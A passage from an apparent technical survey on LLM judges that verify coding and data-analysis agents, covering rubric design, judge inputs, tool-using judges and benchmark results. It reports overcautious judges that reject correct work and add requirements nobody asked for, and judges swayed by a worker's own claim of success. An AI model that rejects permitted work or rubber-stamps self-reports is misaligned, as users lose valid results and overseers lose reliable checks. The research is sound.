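The leads of 3.5 and 4.0 points over the judge without criteria are only slightly larger than the standard error of about 3 points, although the difference is in the same direction for both models. When Sonnet wrote the criteria from the issue description alone, the results fell by 4.0 and 1.4 points. These criteria were vaguer. For example, one required a change to the file containing the relevant logic, while the agent that had read the repository named the exact class and file. Writing a list of criteria cost about $0.25 per issue, and applying it cost $0.003 per patch.

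The criteria also exposed faults that the hidden tests missed. In the plotting library Matplotlib, saving a figure with a small inset chart could crash the program. One patch avoided the crash by returning an empty box instead of the inset's real dimensions. It passed the tests, but the saved layout ignored the inset. The criteria revealed the problem because they required the fix to preserve the inset's position and size.

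Agentic Rubrics would need changes before it could be used to decide when an agent should stop. If the weights add up to 40, a patch that fails one essential criterion (weight 3) scores 37/40, or 0.925, while a patch that fails four trivial ones (weight 1 each) scores 0.90, so the broken patch gets the higher score. But requiring every criterion to pass would be too strict, since even the correct patches written by the projects' own developers averaged 0.82 under Sonnet's criteria. An unnecessary criterion does little harm when ranking patches if they all fail it, but it blocks correct work when every criterion must pass.

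### Agreeing on the criteria before coding

Anthropic's 2026 system for building whole applications sets the criteria even earlier. A planner expands a short request into a specification, and the worker builds one feature at a time in stages called sprints. Before the worker writes any code for a sprint, it negotiates a *sprint contract* with the judge. The worker proposes what it will build and how to check it, the judge reviews the proposal, and they exchange files until they agree. One contract, for the level editor in an app for making video games, had 27 criteria.

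At the end of the sprint, the judge tested the running application against the contract. It also graded the product's depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade fell below its minimum, the sprint failed and the worker received detailed feedback.

Setting the criteria in a contract before work begins makes it harder for the judge to adjust its idea of "done" to the work it sees. It also tells the worker what the judge will check. However, Anthropic's engineer compared the complete system with a single agent, so the contract's own contribution is unknown. After moving to the stronger model Claude Opus 4.6, the engineer removed the sprints and had the judge assess the whole build at the end.

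### When the criteria are wrong or incomplete

Two models can agree on a contract without either having understood the user. Like a worker's own tests, the contract can repeat a misunderstanding of net sales, and the judge will then accept a wrong total because it meets the contract. Anthropic kept its specifications general to avoid a related problem, in which a wrong technical detail at the planning stage carries through to all the later work.

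The wording of criteria can also influence the worker in unintended ways. In Anthropic's design experiments, the phrase "museum quality" made the pages look more alike. The judge also misses faults that it doesn't test for. For example, the finished game maker still had bugs in deeply nested features that the judge had not tested thoroughly.

Asgari and colleagues measured how much the content of a list of criteria matters. With six criteria written by a person for each cloud system, the judge passed 95.8% of correct reports and caught every flawed one. With shorter lists, it passed just as many correct reports but caught fewer flawed ones, 52.1% with two criteria and 74.0% with four. With twelve criteria written by Claude Opus 5.5, it also caught every flawed report but passed only 4.2% of the correct ones. Most of these wrongful failures came from criteria that required something the task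 did not, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. Changing the judge model moved these figures by only a few percentage points.

Asking a model to improve a list of criteria made the list worse. In one experiment, a model started from criteria written by a person and added requirements until the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. In another, Opus revised its list after seeing 36 reports labelled right or wrong, and added a general check for missing weaknesses. When a model later reviewed this list without labels, it deleted the check as too vague, and the share of unanticipated omissions that the list caught fell from 100% to between 8% and 25%. A person should therefore approve changes to the criteria, or the team should test the changes on a few labelled examples.

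### Why more elaborate prompts can backfire

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, tested the effect of asking the judge for an explanation and a proposed fix as well as a verdict. They used more than 700 short Python tasks, each with one correct and one buggy solution. Five models had to decide from the text alone whether the code met the requirement. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, and another asked for a verdict followed by a short explanation. The "full" prompt asked for a verdict and, if it was "no", an explanation and corrected code.

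The table gives the results on HumanEval, with the three prompts in that order.

| Judge | Correct code refused | Buggy code passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% → 58.5% → 73.2% | 2.4% → 0% → 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% → 34.1% → 36.0% | 2.4% → 1.2% → 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% → 23.2% → 34.1% | 8.5% → 7.3% → 5.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% → 86.6% → 84.1% | 17.1% → 6.7% → 6.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% → 31.1% → 48.8% | 6.7% → 14.6% → 4.9% |

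The full prompt made every judge stricter than the simple prompt did. For GPT-4o, it led to 4 fewer false acceptances and 77 more false rejections. But asking Mistral for an explanation but not a fix made it more lenient, and on QuixBugs, a set of 40 small programs, adding the request for a fix raised Llama's false acceptance rate from 5% to 30%.

These are older models, and the tasks are single functions. The judges also gave their verdicts before explaining them, so the explanations could not inform the verdicts. The results therefore apply only to asking for a justification afterwards. They don't show whether reasoning before the verdict helps, as it did in the small test by Zheng and colleagues.

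Jin and Chen also classified 4,190 explanations for false rejections. Nearly half (48%) described a supposed flaw in the logic, often without an example of an input that would fail. Another 14% relied on a requirement that the task did not contain. Jin and Chen suggest that the judge cite the exact requirement and give a concrete counterexample. Even when GPT-4o correctly rejected buggy HumanEval code, it described the symptom correctly in 98% of cases but the type of bug in only 59%. A worker should therefore check the judge's explanation before acting on it.

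### A sample prompt

The following prompt for the Kestrel Books query combines these findings. It is an illustration, and its wording is untested.

| Part | Sample wording |
|---|---|
| Task | Check whether this work answers the question. Do not rewrite or improve it. |
| Material | The question, the handbook's definition of net sales, the plan, the code and its output |
| Criteria | (1) The plan subtracts refunds from completed payments. (2) The code selects Kestrel Books and the dates from 1 April to 30 June 2025. (3) The code correctly identifies completed payments and refunds. (4) The output gives one total in euros. (5) The evidence supports that total. |
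| Limits | Use only requirements from the question or the handbook. Ignore style and speed. |
| Evidence | For each criterion, first cite the line or value that settles it. For a failure, show which requirement the work breaks and how. |
| Answers | "Met", "not met" or "cannot tell". If you cannot tell, name the missing evidence. |
| Omissions | Does the question ask for anything that these criteria leave out? Quote the words. |

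The criteria cover the four parts of sufficiency, and the judge gives its evidence before each answer. The prompt includes no request for a fix, since the worker can write one. For a long record, the program should send each criterion in a separate call.

Ordinary code can then combine the answers, accepting the work if every criterion is met and the judge finds no omission. If a criterion is not met, the code returns the work with the judge's evidence. If the only obstacle is a "cannot tell", the program should obtain the missing evidence before the worker changes anything. *ShellBench* similarly does not pass work when its judge finds a criterion ambiguous. DataPRM, a judge for data-analysis agents, uses a third verdict for a different purpose.

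A judge may not answer "cannot tell" even when given that option. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) let fact-checking models answer "conflicting" or "not enough evidence" as well as "supported" or "refuted". On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, four models still chose a definite side in 21% to 48% of cases, although the prompt explained the right label in detail and demonstrated it three times. They made the same mistake at similar rates when evidence was missing. Xu then asked two of the models, in a fresh conversation, only whether the evidence conflicted. They recognised the conflict in about two thirds of the claims they had got wrong. Fact-checking is not code review, but this result favours asking the judge about the evidence separately and leaving the final decision to the program.

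In the state with the wrong status name, the code looks for "refunded", but the material doesn't list the statuses the table uses. The right answer to criterion 3 is therefore "cannot tell", with that list as the missing evidence. One line of code would print the list, and the answer would then be "not met".

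## What evidence to show the judge

In the last example, the judge's input did not list the statuses in the payments table, so the judge could not determine whether the code selected the refunds. A better prompt would not have helped, because a judge can only detect faults that show in its input. Different kinds of input reveal different faults.

| Input | Faults it can expose | Kestrel Books example | Faults that remain hidden |
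|---|---|---|---|
| Question and plan | Missing or mistaken steps | The plan adds up all amounts | Code that departs from the plan |
| Code | Departures from the plan | The code never subtracts the refunds | Values that don't match the data |
| Printed output | Missing or implausible answers | The output is a row count, with no amount | A wrong number that looks plausible |
| Error messages | Crashes | The code uses a column that doesn't exist | Any mistake that lets the code run |
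| Description of the data | False assumptions about columns and values | The code looks for "refunded", but the table uses "refund" | Mistakes in combining correct values |

The judge can detect some faults only by comparing two of these inputs. For example, the filter for "refunded" looks reasonable in the code, and a list of statuses looks normal by itself.

Nam and colleagues give an example from DABstep. The task was to find the three countries where one merchant's NexPay transactions had the highest average value in the last quarter of 2023. NexPay is a card scheme in the payments table, but an agent built on ReAct failed to find it. The agent wrote in a code comment that it would assume the question was flawed, then averaged the transactions of all card schemes. A judge could detect the missing filter from the code, but would need a description of the data to detect that the assumption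 was false. DS-STAR's solution included the filter but selected the days from 1 October onwards without selecting a year. This is harmless if every payment dates from 2023, but a judge could not check that from the code or the printed list of countries.

Warnings and skipped errors are more useful evidence for DS-STAR's judge than error messages, because a debugger repairs most crashes before the judge runs. For example, a script that skips unreadable rows still prints a total, and the judge can only detect that the total is incomplete if the script also prints how many rows it skipped.

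### Why the verdict needs execution results

Two versions of round 3 in the Kestrel Books example have the same plan. One uses the right status name and prints €42,600, while the other uses the wrong one and prints €44,100. A judge that receives only the question and the plan has identical input in both cases, so it passes both with the same probability, a. Its error rates on such pairs are therefore:

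false acceptance rate + false rejection rate = a + (1 − a) = 1

A coin flip has the same sum. A stricter prompt or a stronger model can change a, but that only exchanges one kind of mistake for the other. To do better, the judge needs evidence that differs between the two versions, such as the code together with the list of statuses.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) makes the same argument in terms of information theory and tests it on written text. In one example, an assistant replied that its sources did not give the cost of adding a second floor to a house. A judge that saw only this reply found no fault with it in three attempts. When the judge also received the sources, it pointed out that one of them gave a price range. On a set of labelled claims, three judges whose prices differed 10- to 17-fold had balanced accuracies of 56.5% to 58.7% without the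 source text and 77.5% to 79.5% with it.

Feedback from a judge that lacks evidence can also make the next revision worse. Kumar and colleagues had a model revise its answers to tasks with explicit constraints, such as a required format. When the feedback came from a judge that had not seen the task, the share of constraints met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the model to revise without any feedback raised it to 87%. The drop was nearly as large when the judge saw the user's request but not the constraints, which is a more likely omission in practice. In data analysis, a similar judge would see the question about net sales but not the handbook's definition.

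These experiments did not involve code, and most of the theory's numerical predictions failed, so the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size. Evidence from programming contests is consistent with that direction. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) describes an early setup in which the judges received an identifier for each problem instead of its text, so they rated algorithms without knowing the specification. More context improved the ratings, but the benefit varied by judge.

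### DS-STAR's test of its judge's inputs

Nam and colleagues tested grounding directly by removing the code and the execution result from the judge's prompt, so the judge had to compare the plan with the query. The intervals are again calculated as if the two versions were independent samples.

| What the judge received | Easy tasks solved (of 72) | Hard tasks solved (of 378) |
|---|---|---|
| Query, plan, code and execution result | 63 (87.50%) | 171 (45.24%) |
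| Query and plan | 60 (83.33%) | 166 (43.92%) |
| Change in points, with 95% interval | −4.2 (−15.7 to +7.3) | −1.3 (−8.4 to +5.8) |

The data don't support either of the two conclusions Nam and colleagues draw, that the extra inputs consistently help and that the design of the judge's prompt has little effect on performance. On hard tasks, the data are compatible with hiding the evidence causing either a loss of eight points or a gain of almost six.

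A paired comparison would not make the result on hard tasks statistically significant. Even in the most favourable case, where the two versions differed on exactly five tasks and the full version solved all five, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in 16. Over all 450 tasks, the full version's lead of eight would be significant only if the two versions disagreed on at most 12 tasks. With independent samples, reliably detecting a gap of 1.3 points would take about 22,000 tasks per version.

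This test could also understate the value of execution results. The judge that wasn't shown them still received them indirectly through the plan, because the planner reads the latest output before writing the next step. In the logged run for Rafa_AI, one plan step contained the total of €686.48 that an earlier script had printed. The router could also still see the output, so it could direct repairs after a refusal.

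Neither version of the judge received the file descriptions, so even when it saw the code, it often had nothing to check the column names and values against. Removing the descriptions from the whole system lowered the score on hard tasks by 18 points. This does not prove that the judge would benefit from them, but it makes them the most promising addition to its prompt. Including them would cost roughly two cents per verdict at the token counts and prices that Nam and colleagues report.

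A judge with more evidence may reject more wrong work, but the system's score improves only if the worker can then repair that work. To measure the effect on the judge separately, evaluators could run it on the same saved states with and without the execution results, and check its verdicts against correctness labels.

### Errors that a clean output does not show

Execution results help only if they contain traces of the error. The two silent errors described earlier, the merged rankings and the lost year, both come from joins. A join combines two tables by matching rows that share a value, called the key. If a_k rows of the first table and b_k rows of the second have the key k, an inner join, which keeps only matching rows, produces:

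rows in the result = Σ_k a_k × b_k

Yan and colleagues describe a merge of two top-five rankings that had no key, so it matched every row of one ranking with every row of the other and produced 25 rows. Two rankings side by side should fill only five. A judge that saw only the first few rows might notice nothing unusual, but the row counts, "5 and 5 before, 25 after", would have exposed the error. Pairing the entries by rank fixed it.

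An inner join drops a year if either table has no rows for it, because the number of joined rows for each year is the product of its row counts in the two tables. Suppose a sales table has one row for each year from 2019 to 2023, and a budget table has one row for each of those years except 2021. The joined table has four rows, and any total or trend the agent calculates from it leaves out 2021.

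A row count would reveal the missing year here, but not if the budget table also had two rows for 2022. The result would then have 1 + 1 + 0 + 2 + 1 = 5 rows, as expected, even though 2021 is missing and 2022 appears twice. The code should therefore also print the keys that have no match (here, 2021) and the keys that occur more than once (here, 2022).

The judge needs a complete list of a column's values to conclude that a filter value doesn't exist. If "refunded" is missing from the first ten rows of the payments table, it may still occur further down, but if the code prints every status in the column and "refunded" is not among them, the filter is certainly wrong. RADAR, a system by Yan and colleagues, rejects a filter value only when it has the full list. A worker can show that a list is complete by printing the number of distinct values next to it.

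Such printouts help more with some errors than with others. A row count can show that a join went wrong, but not that the user meant a different set of merchants. In Yan and colleagues' audit, 12.4% of the results that DS-STAR delivered were wrong mainly because of a faulty data transformation, and 17.6% mainly because the agent chose the wrong scope or selection. RADAR, which records observations like these and checks operations against them, reduced the first kind of error to 3.7% but the second only to 15.6%.

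### What the worker's code should print

The worker's instructions can require a few lines of output after each operation. RADAR also records most of the items below.

| Operation | What to print | Faults this can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Load a file | File name, columns, number of rows, range of dates | Wrong or incomplete file |
| Filter rows | Rows before and after, every value in the column with its count | Misspelt values, unintended exclusions |
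| Join tables | Rows in each table and in the result, unmatched keys, repeated keys | Lost or multiplied rows |
| Convert a column | Missing values before and after, smallest and largest value | Failed conversions, wrong units |
| Add up or average | Rows and subtotal for each group | Groups that don't belong |

In round 2 of the Kestrel Books example, the evidence in the last row of this table would have been enough to catch the error. Given a subtotal for each status next to the €48,300, a judge with the handbook's definition could have seen that the total included refused payments and that refunds had been added to it.

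The code should print values and leave the conclusions to the judge, because a line such as "all checks passed" shows only that the worker judged its work acceptable. Having the surrounding program produce the routine counts is even safer, since a worker that has overlooked a problem may also fail to print the numbers that would reveal it.

Long output is a fairly small problem, at least for text. In Kumar and colleagues' tests, the share of errors the judge found fell by only 2 to 5 percentage points when the true source was buried among ten irrelevant documents. With only the most relevant 11% of a source, the judge still found 98% as many errors, so a short excerpt can be enough if it is the right one. A plausible but wrong document did more harm, raising the number of false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. By analogy, a program should take particular care never to give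 the judge output from an earlier version of the script.

### Judges that read code without running it

Running code can require a separate environment for each repository, and good tests may not exist, so researchers have built judges that read the work without running it. These judges often perform well. They are usually called "execution-free", but some receive more execution evidence than that label suggests.

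Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-RM*, trained a model for this purpose on about 100,000 logs of coding agents at work, which they had labelled using tests. The judge reads the complete log and the final patch, then answers whether the agent resolved the request. The score comes from the probabilities of the two possible answers:

score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

SWE-RM runs nothing itself, but the log it reads includes the responses to the worker's commands, so it can read the results of any tests the worker ran. It resembles DS-STAR's judge in this respect.

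Using SWE-RM as the judge to choose among 32 attempts at each issue in SWE-bench Verified raised the share of solved issues from 51.6% to 62.0% for the worker Qwen3-Coder-Flash, and from 67.0% to 74.6% for Qwen3-Coder-Max. The gain depended on fitting the whole log into the judge's context. In a separate test with Qwen3-Coder-Max, only 12.5% of the logs fit within a limit of 32,000 tokens, and the share of solved issues was 67.4%, hardly better than a single attempt. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, every log fit and the share rose to 74.4%.

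A loop needs a usable score threshold as well as a good ranking. Shum and colleagues measured the AUC, the probability that a correct attempt scores higher than an incorrect one. SWE-RM's AUC was 0.77 to 0.78, so in more than a fifth of pairs the incorrect attempt scored at least as high. Its scores were well calibrated, differing from actual success rates by about five percentage points on average. Judges that improve selection by similar amounts can still differ in AUC and calibration. Two earlier versions of the judge improved selection by 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and one was three times better calibrated than the other.

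*SWE-World* (2026) describes a judge that predicts a detailed test report before it gives a score. Using this judge to choose among eight attempts raised the share of solved issues from 55.0% to 68.2%, compared with about 59.5% for two earlier judges. Predicting what each test would do may make the judge account for how the code behaves, but the earlier judges also differ in other ways, so this step may not explain all of the extra gain.

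*Agentic Code Reasoning* (Ugare and Chandra, 2026) uses prompting alone. Its judge can search and read a project's files but cannot run its code. To compare two patches, the judge must fill in a template with what each patch changes, how each test would proceed through the code, and what conclusion follows. In an example from the web framework Django, two patches had to print the last two digits of a year, and one of them called a function named "format". Without the template, the judge treated this as Python's built-in function and declared the patches equivalent. With the template, it looked up the name and found that the file defined its own "format", which took a date and would crash on a number.

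On 200 real patches, half of them correct, Claude Opus 4.5 reached 93.0% accuracy with this template. It reached 87.0% when it explored the files without the template and 86.0% in a single call without exploring. But the judge also received the correct patch and the test code. Measuring only how closely a patch's text resembled the correct one gave 73% accuracy. The 93% therefore applies to grading against a reference answer, and a judge in a coding agent's loop that has no reference answer will probably do worse.

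The harder test used 170 pairs of patches, selected to include similar-looking patches with different test results. The judge had to decide whether both patches in a pair would get the same results. The template raised overall accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, but the judge took nearly three times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from pairs with the same results, where accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0%. On pairs with different results, it rose only from 78.6% to 82.9%, so the judge still missed about one real difference in six. If one patch in such a pair were correct, that mistake would mean wrongly accepting the other.

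Ugare and Chandra found that the judge sometimes assumed what a function did without following it to the end, or guessed the behaviour of an outside library from its name. Running the code would often settle such questions.

### Combining the two kinds of evidence

*R2E-Gym* (Jain, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared both approaches on the same attempts. It trained one model to write tests for each issue and another to judge the log and the patch without running anything. The table also includes results from Shum and colleagues and Raghavendra and colleagues. Each figure is the share of SWE-bench Verified issues solved. The workers and number of attempts differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

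| Source and worker | One attempt | Chosen by running written tests | Chosen by reading | Chosen by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, R2E-Gym-32B | 34.4% | 43.7% | 42.8% | 51.0% |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 62.0% | – |
| Shum and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 74.6% | – |
| Raghavendra and colleagues, Qwen3-Coder | 39.6% | 49.0% | 54.2% | – |

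In the last three rows, reading did better than running model-written tests, but the tests were poor, so this doesn't show that reading is better than execution in general. Jain and colleagues found that for most issues, fewer than 20% of the generated tests distinguished the best-ranked correct patches from the incorrect ones. Many tests did not reproduce the bug, and others failed even on the correct solution. For a small share of issues, up to 10% of the tests passed wrong patches and failed correct ones.

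The worker's own remarks can sway a judge that reads the work. When Jain and colleagues removed the log and left only the patch, the share of solved issues fell from 42.8% to 37.6%, so the log helped the judge. But in one wrong solution that the judge accepted, the passages that most influenced its internal processing included the worker's statement that the fix worked. Raghavendra and colleagues withheld the log from their judge to avoid this kind of influence. A compromise is to show the judge the commands and their results without the worker's commentary.

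Because the weaknesses differ, the two approaches can correct each other. Jain and colleagues first kept only the attempts with the highest scores from the reading judge, then ranked these by:

combined score = number of generated tests passed + reading judge's score

The judge's score lies between 0 and 1, so in the sum it only decides between attempts that pass the same number of tests. The first step limits the harm from bad tests, since an attempt the judge rates poorly cannot win by passing them. The procedure also discards attempts that break more of the project's existing tests than others. The existing tests alone raised the result from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests raised it to 51.0%. The gain of about seven points over either approach alone is roughly twice its standard error.

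Raghavendra and colleagues also found that combining their criteria with generated tests can work better than using either alone. Shum and colleagues used both signals to train a worker, which solved 54.8% of the issues in a single attempt, compared with 51.8% after training on test results alone. But they used reference tests, so their result applies less directly to work without a reference answer.

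None of these experiments tested when a loop should stop. The simplest rule is to stop and accept the work only if it passes the available tests and the judge approves it. Suppose the tests pass 40% of wrong work, the judge passes 15%, and each rejects 10% of correct work. If their errors are independent, together they pass 0.40 × 0.15 = 6% of wrong work and reject 1 − 0.90 × 0.90 = 19% of correct work. The benefit shrinks if both rely on the same mistaken assumption, such as a wrong definition of net sales.

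## Letting the judge run its own checks

A judge that only reads depends on the worker to print the evidence it needs. A *tool-using judge* can run code, query data or open files before it gives its verdict, so it can get missing evidence itself. It might list the values in a column, recompute a total a different way, open a saved chart or write a test.

### A check on a join

Suppose the analyst also wants Kestrel Books' net sales by country. Each payment has a shop number, and a third file lists each shop's country. The worker combines the two tables with an inner join and adds up the net sales. Its code prints €29,400 for Ireland and €16,400 for the Netherlands, which looks plausible. The judge then runs three queries.

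| Query | Result | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Net sales from the payments table alone | €42,600 | The two countries add up to €45,800, which is €3,200 too much |
| Shop numbers that the shop list repeats or lacks | Shop 13 appears twice, shop 14 is missing | The join counted shop 13 twice and dropped shop 14 |
| Net sales of these two shops | €8,200 and €5,000 | 8,200 − 5,000 = 3,200, which explains the whole gap |

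The judge can now reject the work and give a precise reason. The worker should count shop 13 once and report the €5,000 from shop 14 separately, because the files don't list shop 14's country.

The first query needs no reference answer because it computes the same total in two ways. If the results differ, at least one is wrong. Matching results could still both be wrong if they rely on the same wrong definition of net sales. The judge should also work on a copy of the data or with read-only access, so that its checks cannot change the work.

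### DataPRM

In *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, DataPRM, to make such checks after each step of a data analysis. DataPRM is a process reward model, which scores individual steps as well as whole attempts. Such models had worked well in mathematics, where the text usually contains everything a judge needs.

Qiu and colleagues first tested three existing process reward models on part of DABstep. The worker made up to 16 attempts at each question, and the scoring model picked one. One model raised accuracy from 32.7% to 40.0%, but none did better than a majority vote, which takes the most frequent answer.

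The scoring models made two opposite mistakes. They missed silent errors, as when a worker claimed to have drawn a 5.5 km risk zone on a map. The scoring model marked the step correct because the code reported that it had saved the image, but the zone was not in the image. The models also often gave low scores to useful exploration, even when the attempt ended with a correct answer. For example, one worker guessed a column name, got an error message and used it to learn how the data was organised. A search that drops low-scoring attempts would therefore discard some good ones.

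DataPRM has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, which is small for a current language model. For each step, it receives the question, all the earlier steps with their results, its own earlier verdicts and the new step. It then works much like the worker. It reasons about what to check, writes code, runs it on the data and reads the result, and it repeats this until it is ready to decide. Two extra tools let it send questions about long documents and images to other models. It ends with a short explanation and one of three scores:

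- **1:** the step is sound and advances the solution.
- **0.5:** the step contains a minor error, such as a wrong file path, but the resulting feedback lets the worker correct it.
- **0:** the step contains a fundamental error from which the attempt cannot recover.

On this scale, a crash can score higher than a run that finishes without errors. In the Kestrel Books example, a misspelt column name should score 0.5 because the error message exposes the mistake. A filter for "refunded" that matches nothing should score 0 because nothing will alert the worker to the mistake.

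To build the training data, Qiu and colleagues had a worker attempt each question four times and kept those where the final answers differed. One model proposed labels and error types for the steps, people checked the explanations of these types, and a second model used them as examples when it assigned the final scores. This produced more than 7,000 training examples without reference answers. In a spot check of 100 labels, 86 were right. Filtering the data for consistency did not help. The three filters gave 39.3% to 40.0% on DABstep, compared with 40.9% for the unfiltered data.

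Qiu and colleagues report that using DataPRM to choose among several attempts improved the worker's score by 11.28% on DABstep and by 7.21% on ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks. They don't list the starting scores, but if the gains are percentage points over a single attempt, the worker started at about 29.6% and 18.4%. A comparison with other ways of choosing shows that much of the improvement comes from having 16 attempts to choose from. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of tasks.

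| How the attempt was chosen from 16 | DABstep (of 450) | ScienceAgentBench (of 78) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a scoring model for mathematics | 131 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 as judge | 166 | 19 |
| Majority vote | 171 | 18 |
| The worker, Qwen3-235B, as its own judge | 179 | 19 |
| DataPRM | 184 | 20 |

DataPRM solved 13 more DABstep tasks than a majority vote and 5 more than a judge almost 60 times its size. On ScienceAgentBench, it leads by one or two tasks. A single DABstep score has a standard error of about 10 tasks, so only the large lead over the mathematics model is clearly more than chance. Extra attempts give an unreliable judge more chances to pick a wrong answer that looks right. The mathematics model's score fell from 31.3% with 8 attempts to choose from to 29.1% with 16, while DataPRM's rose from 39.8% to 40.9%.

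An ablation separates the effect of access to the data from that of the three-valued score.

| Version of the judge | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons in text only | 152 | 165 | 175 |
| Writes code over several turns, no access to the data | 153 | 167 | 175 |
| Writes code over several turns, with access | 165 | 171 | 179 |
| With access and the three-valued score (DataPRM) | 167 | 179 | 184 |

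Giving the judge access to the data added 12 tasks when there were 4 attempts, and 4 tasks when there were 8 or 16 attempts. Qiu and colleagues call this access critical, which is a strong word for a gain of one to three percentage points. But access helped at every number of attempts, and letting the judge write code without it added almost nothing. The three-valued score added 2 to 8 tasks.

DataPRM used about 21,500 tokens and 25 seconds per check, compared with 7,100 tokens and 15 seconds for a larger model that only reads the work. Running the checks in parallel cut the time to 3.3 seconds.

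### Exploring a repository

In software engineering, the evidence a judge lacks is often elsewhere in the project. *Dockerless* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge for projects in which nobody has set up an environment to run the tests. The judge first writes two to four questions, such as where the fix belongs, what the code should do, which tests would confirm the fix and what else might break. A separate agent investigates each question with read-only search commands and reports the relevant files and lines. The judge then uses these answers to score the patch.

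In one Matplotlib case, a patch corrected the colour of an axis label with a single inline condition, whereas the developers had rearranged the code around a new variable. The patch passed the hidden tests, but a judge that didn't explore the repository scored it 0.035 out of 1. Dockerless confirmed that the fix reached both the horizontal and vertical axes and scored it 0.996.

On 500 attempts at issues from SWE-bench Verified, half of them correct, Dockerless reached an AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.76 for GPT-5.4 without exploration. On 276 attempts from a benchmark in several programming languages, it reached 0.72, compared with 0.64 for the best alternative. Exploration accounts for only part of this lead. The trained judge reached 0.783 without asking any questions and 0.810 with four. That gain of 0.027 is only slightly larger than the standard error of about 0.02, and asking six or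 eight questions scored slightly lower than asking four.

Dockerless also receives the correct patch and derives its questions from that patch, so it suits training coding agents on solved issues. In a loop without a reference answer, the judge would have to derive its questions from the issue alone, which is harder. The exploration is fairly quick, taking about three minutes per patch, compared with the 38 minutes the worker needed to write one.

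### Coded checks and a model judge

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of judging agents that operate desktop software such as spreadsheets and browsers. Coded checks read the software's state from saved files, databases and programming interfaces. A model judge read the record of the agent's actions and chose screenshots to inspect. People also judged 120 finished tasks. The coded checks agreed with the human judgments on 113 of them, and the model judge on 95.

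Many of the judge's errors involved details that are hard to see. For example, an agent might type two entries into one spreadsheet cell when they belong in two adjacent cells. A screenshot can look right either way, but the saved file shows the difference. The comparison therefore partly reflects the evidence available to each method, and a model judge that could query the same files might have closed much of the gap. The comparison also favours code because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks that their checks could not fully verify. In a diagram, for instance, code may find an arrow and two boxes but be unable to tell whether the arrow visibly connects them.

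The coded checks, which a model had written, at first agreed with people on only 85.2% of the tasks. To find the faults, Wei and colleagues ran an agent on 450 fairly simple tasks and compared the checks with a model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the check was wrong in 76 of these. An automated procedure repaired 68 of the 76, and agreement with people rose to 94.1%. A model judge can help to debug coded checks even if it is less accurate than they are.

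### Checks that need no model verdict

Some mistakes break rules that a program can check by itself. RADAR, a data-analysis system by Yan and colleagues, has the worker submit each operation in a structured form that names its input tables. RADAR records what earlier operations revealed about those tables and compares each new query with that record before running it.

RADAR's rule on filter values, as mentioned earlier, needs a complete list of the column's values. Let d be the number of distinct values in a column, not counting empty fields, and let L be the list of values that RADAR has collected. The list is complete if:

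0 < d ≤ τ and |L| = |set(L)| = d

Here τ is the longest list that RADAR will collect, |L| is the length of the list, and |set(L)| is the number of distinct values in it. If a complete list contains only "USA" and "Canada", RADAR rejects a filter for "United States" and returns the two values. If the list is incomplete, the query runs.

RADAR also rejects column names that exist in none of the inputs. If a query combines two multi-row tables without a matching condition, RADAR asks the worker to add one or confirm that every combination of rows is intended. This rule stopped the merge that had turned two top-five rankings into 25 rows. Because an empty result can be correct, RADAR doesn't reject it but shows the worker the relevant values and join keys and leaves the decision to the worker.

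The rules should rarely block correct work, because they apply only when the evidence is sufficient. One exception is a question whose answer is zero. If an analyst asks how many payments have the status "disputed" and there are none, the filter rule will reject a correct query.

Yan and colleagues tested RADAR without its runtime validation and, separately, without the evidence it collects from files before the analysis starts.

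| | Full RADAR | No runtime validation | No initial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench score | 72.3 | 64.6 | 61.6 |
| DA-Code score | 52.9 | 50.6 | 48.9 |
| DABstep score | 52.4 | 42.2 | 44.2 |
| Silent errors in 1,054 tasks | 289 | 377 | 409 |

Removing validation lowered scores by 7.7, 2.3 and 10.2 points and added 88 silent errors. The drop on DABstep was about 46 tasks, too many to attribute to chance. But this version also lacked RADAR's feedback on suspicious results and its automatic repair of failed queries, so the rules alone may account for only part of the loss. Even the full system made a silent error in 27% of the tasks, most often by choosing the wrong scope, which no general rule can detect.

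Running checks doesn't have to make an agent expensive. On KramaBench, RADAR cost $1.16 for all 104 tasks and took 89 seconds per task, while DS-STAR cost $3.47 and took 307 seconds with the same model.

### When models write the checks

General rules don't cover the requirements of a particular task, so each task needs its own checks. Models can write these checks, but often make them too strict. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 222 agent tasks. For each task, the model received the instructions and environment, but no solutions, and had to write a program that passes every correct solution and fails every wrong one. The researchers then ran these programs on 4,993 hidden cases, including alternative correct solutions.

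Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of the correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of the wrong ones. GPT-6 Astra's programs did best overall, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of wrong ones. Changes to code were harder than average, and across the models the programs accepted only 40.2% of the correct solutions.

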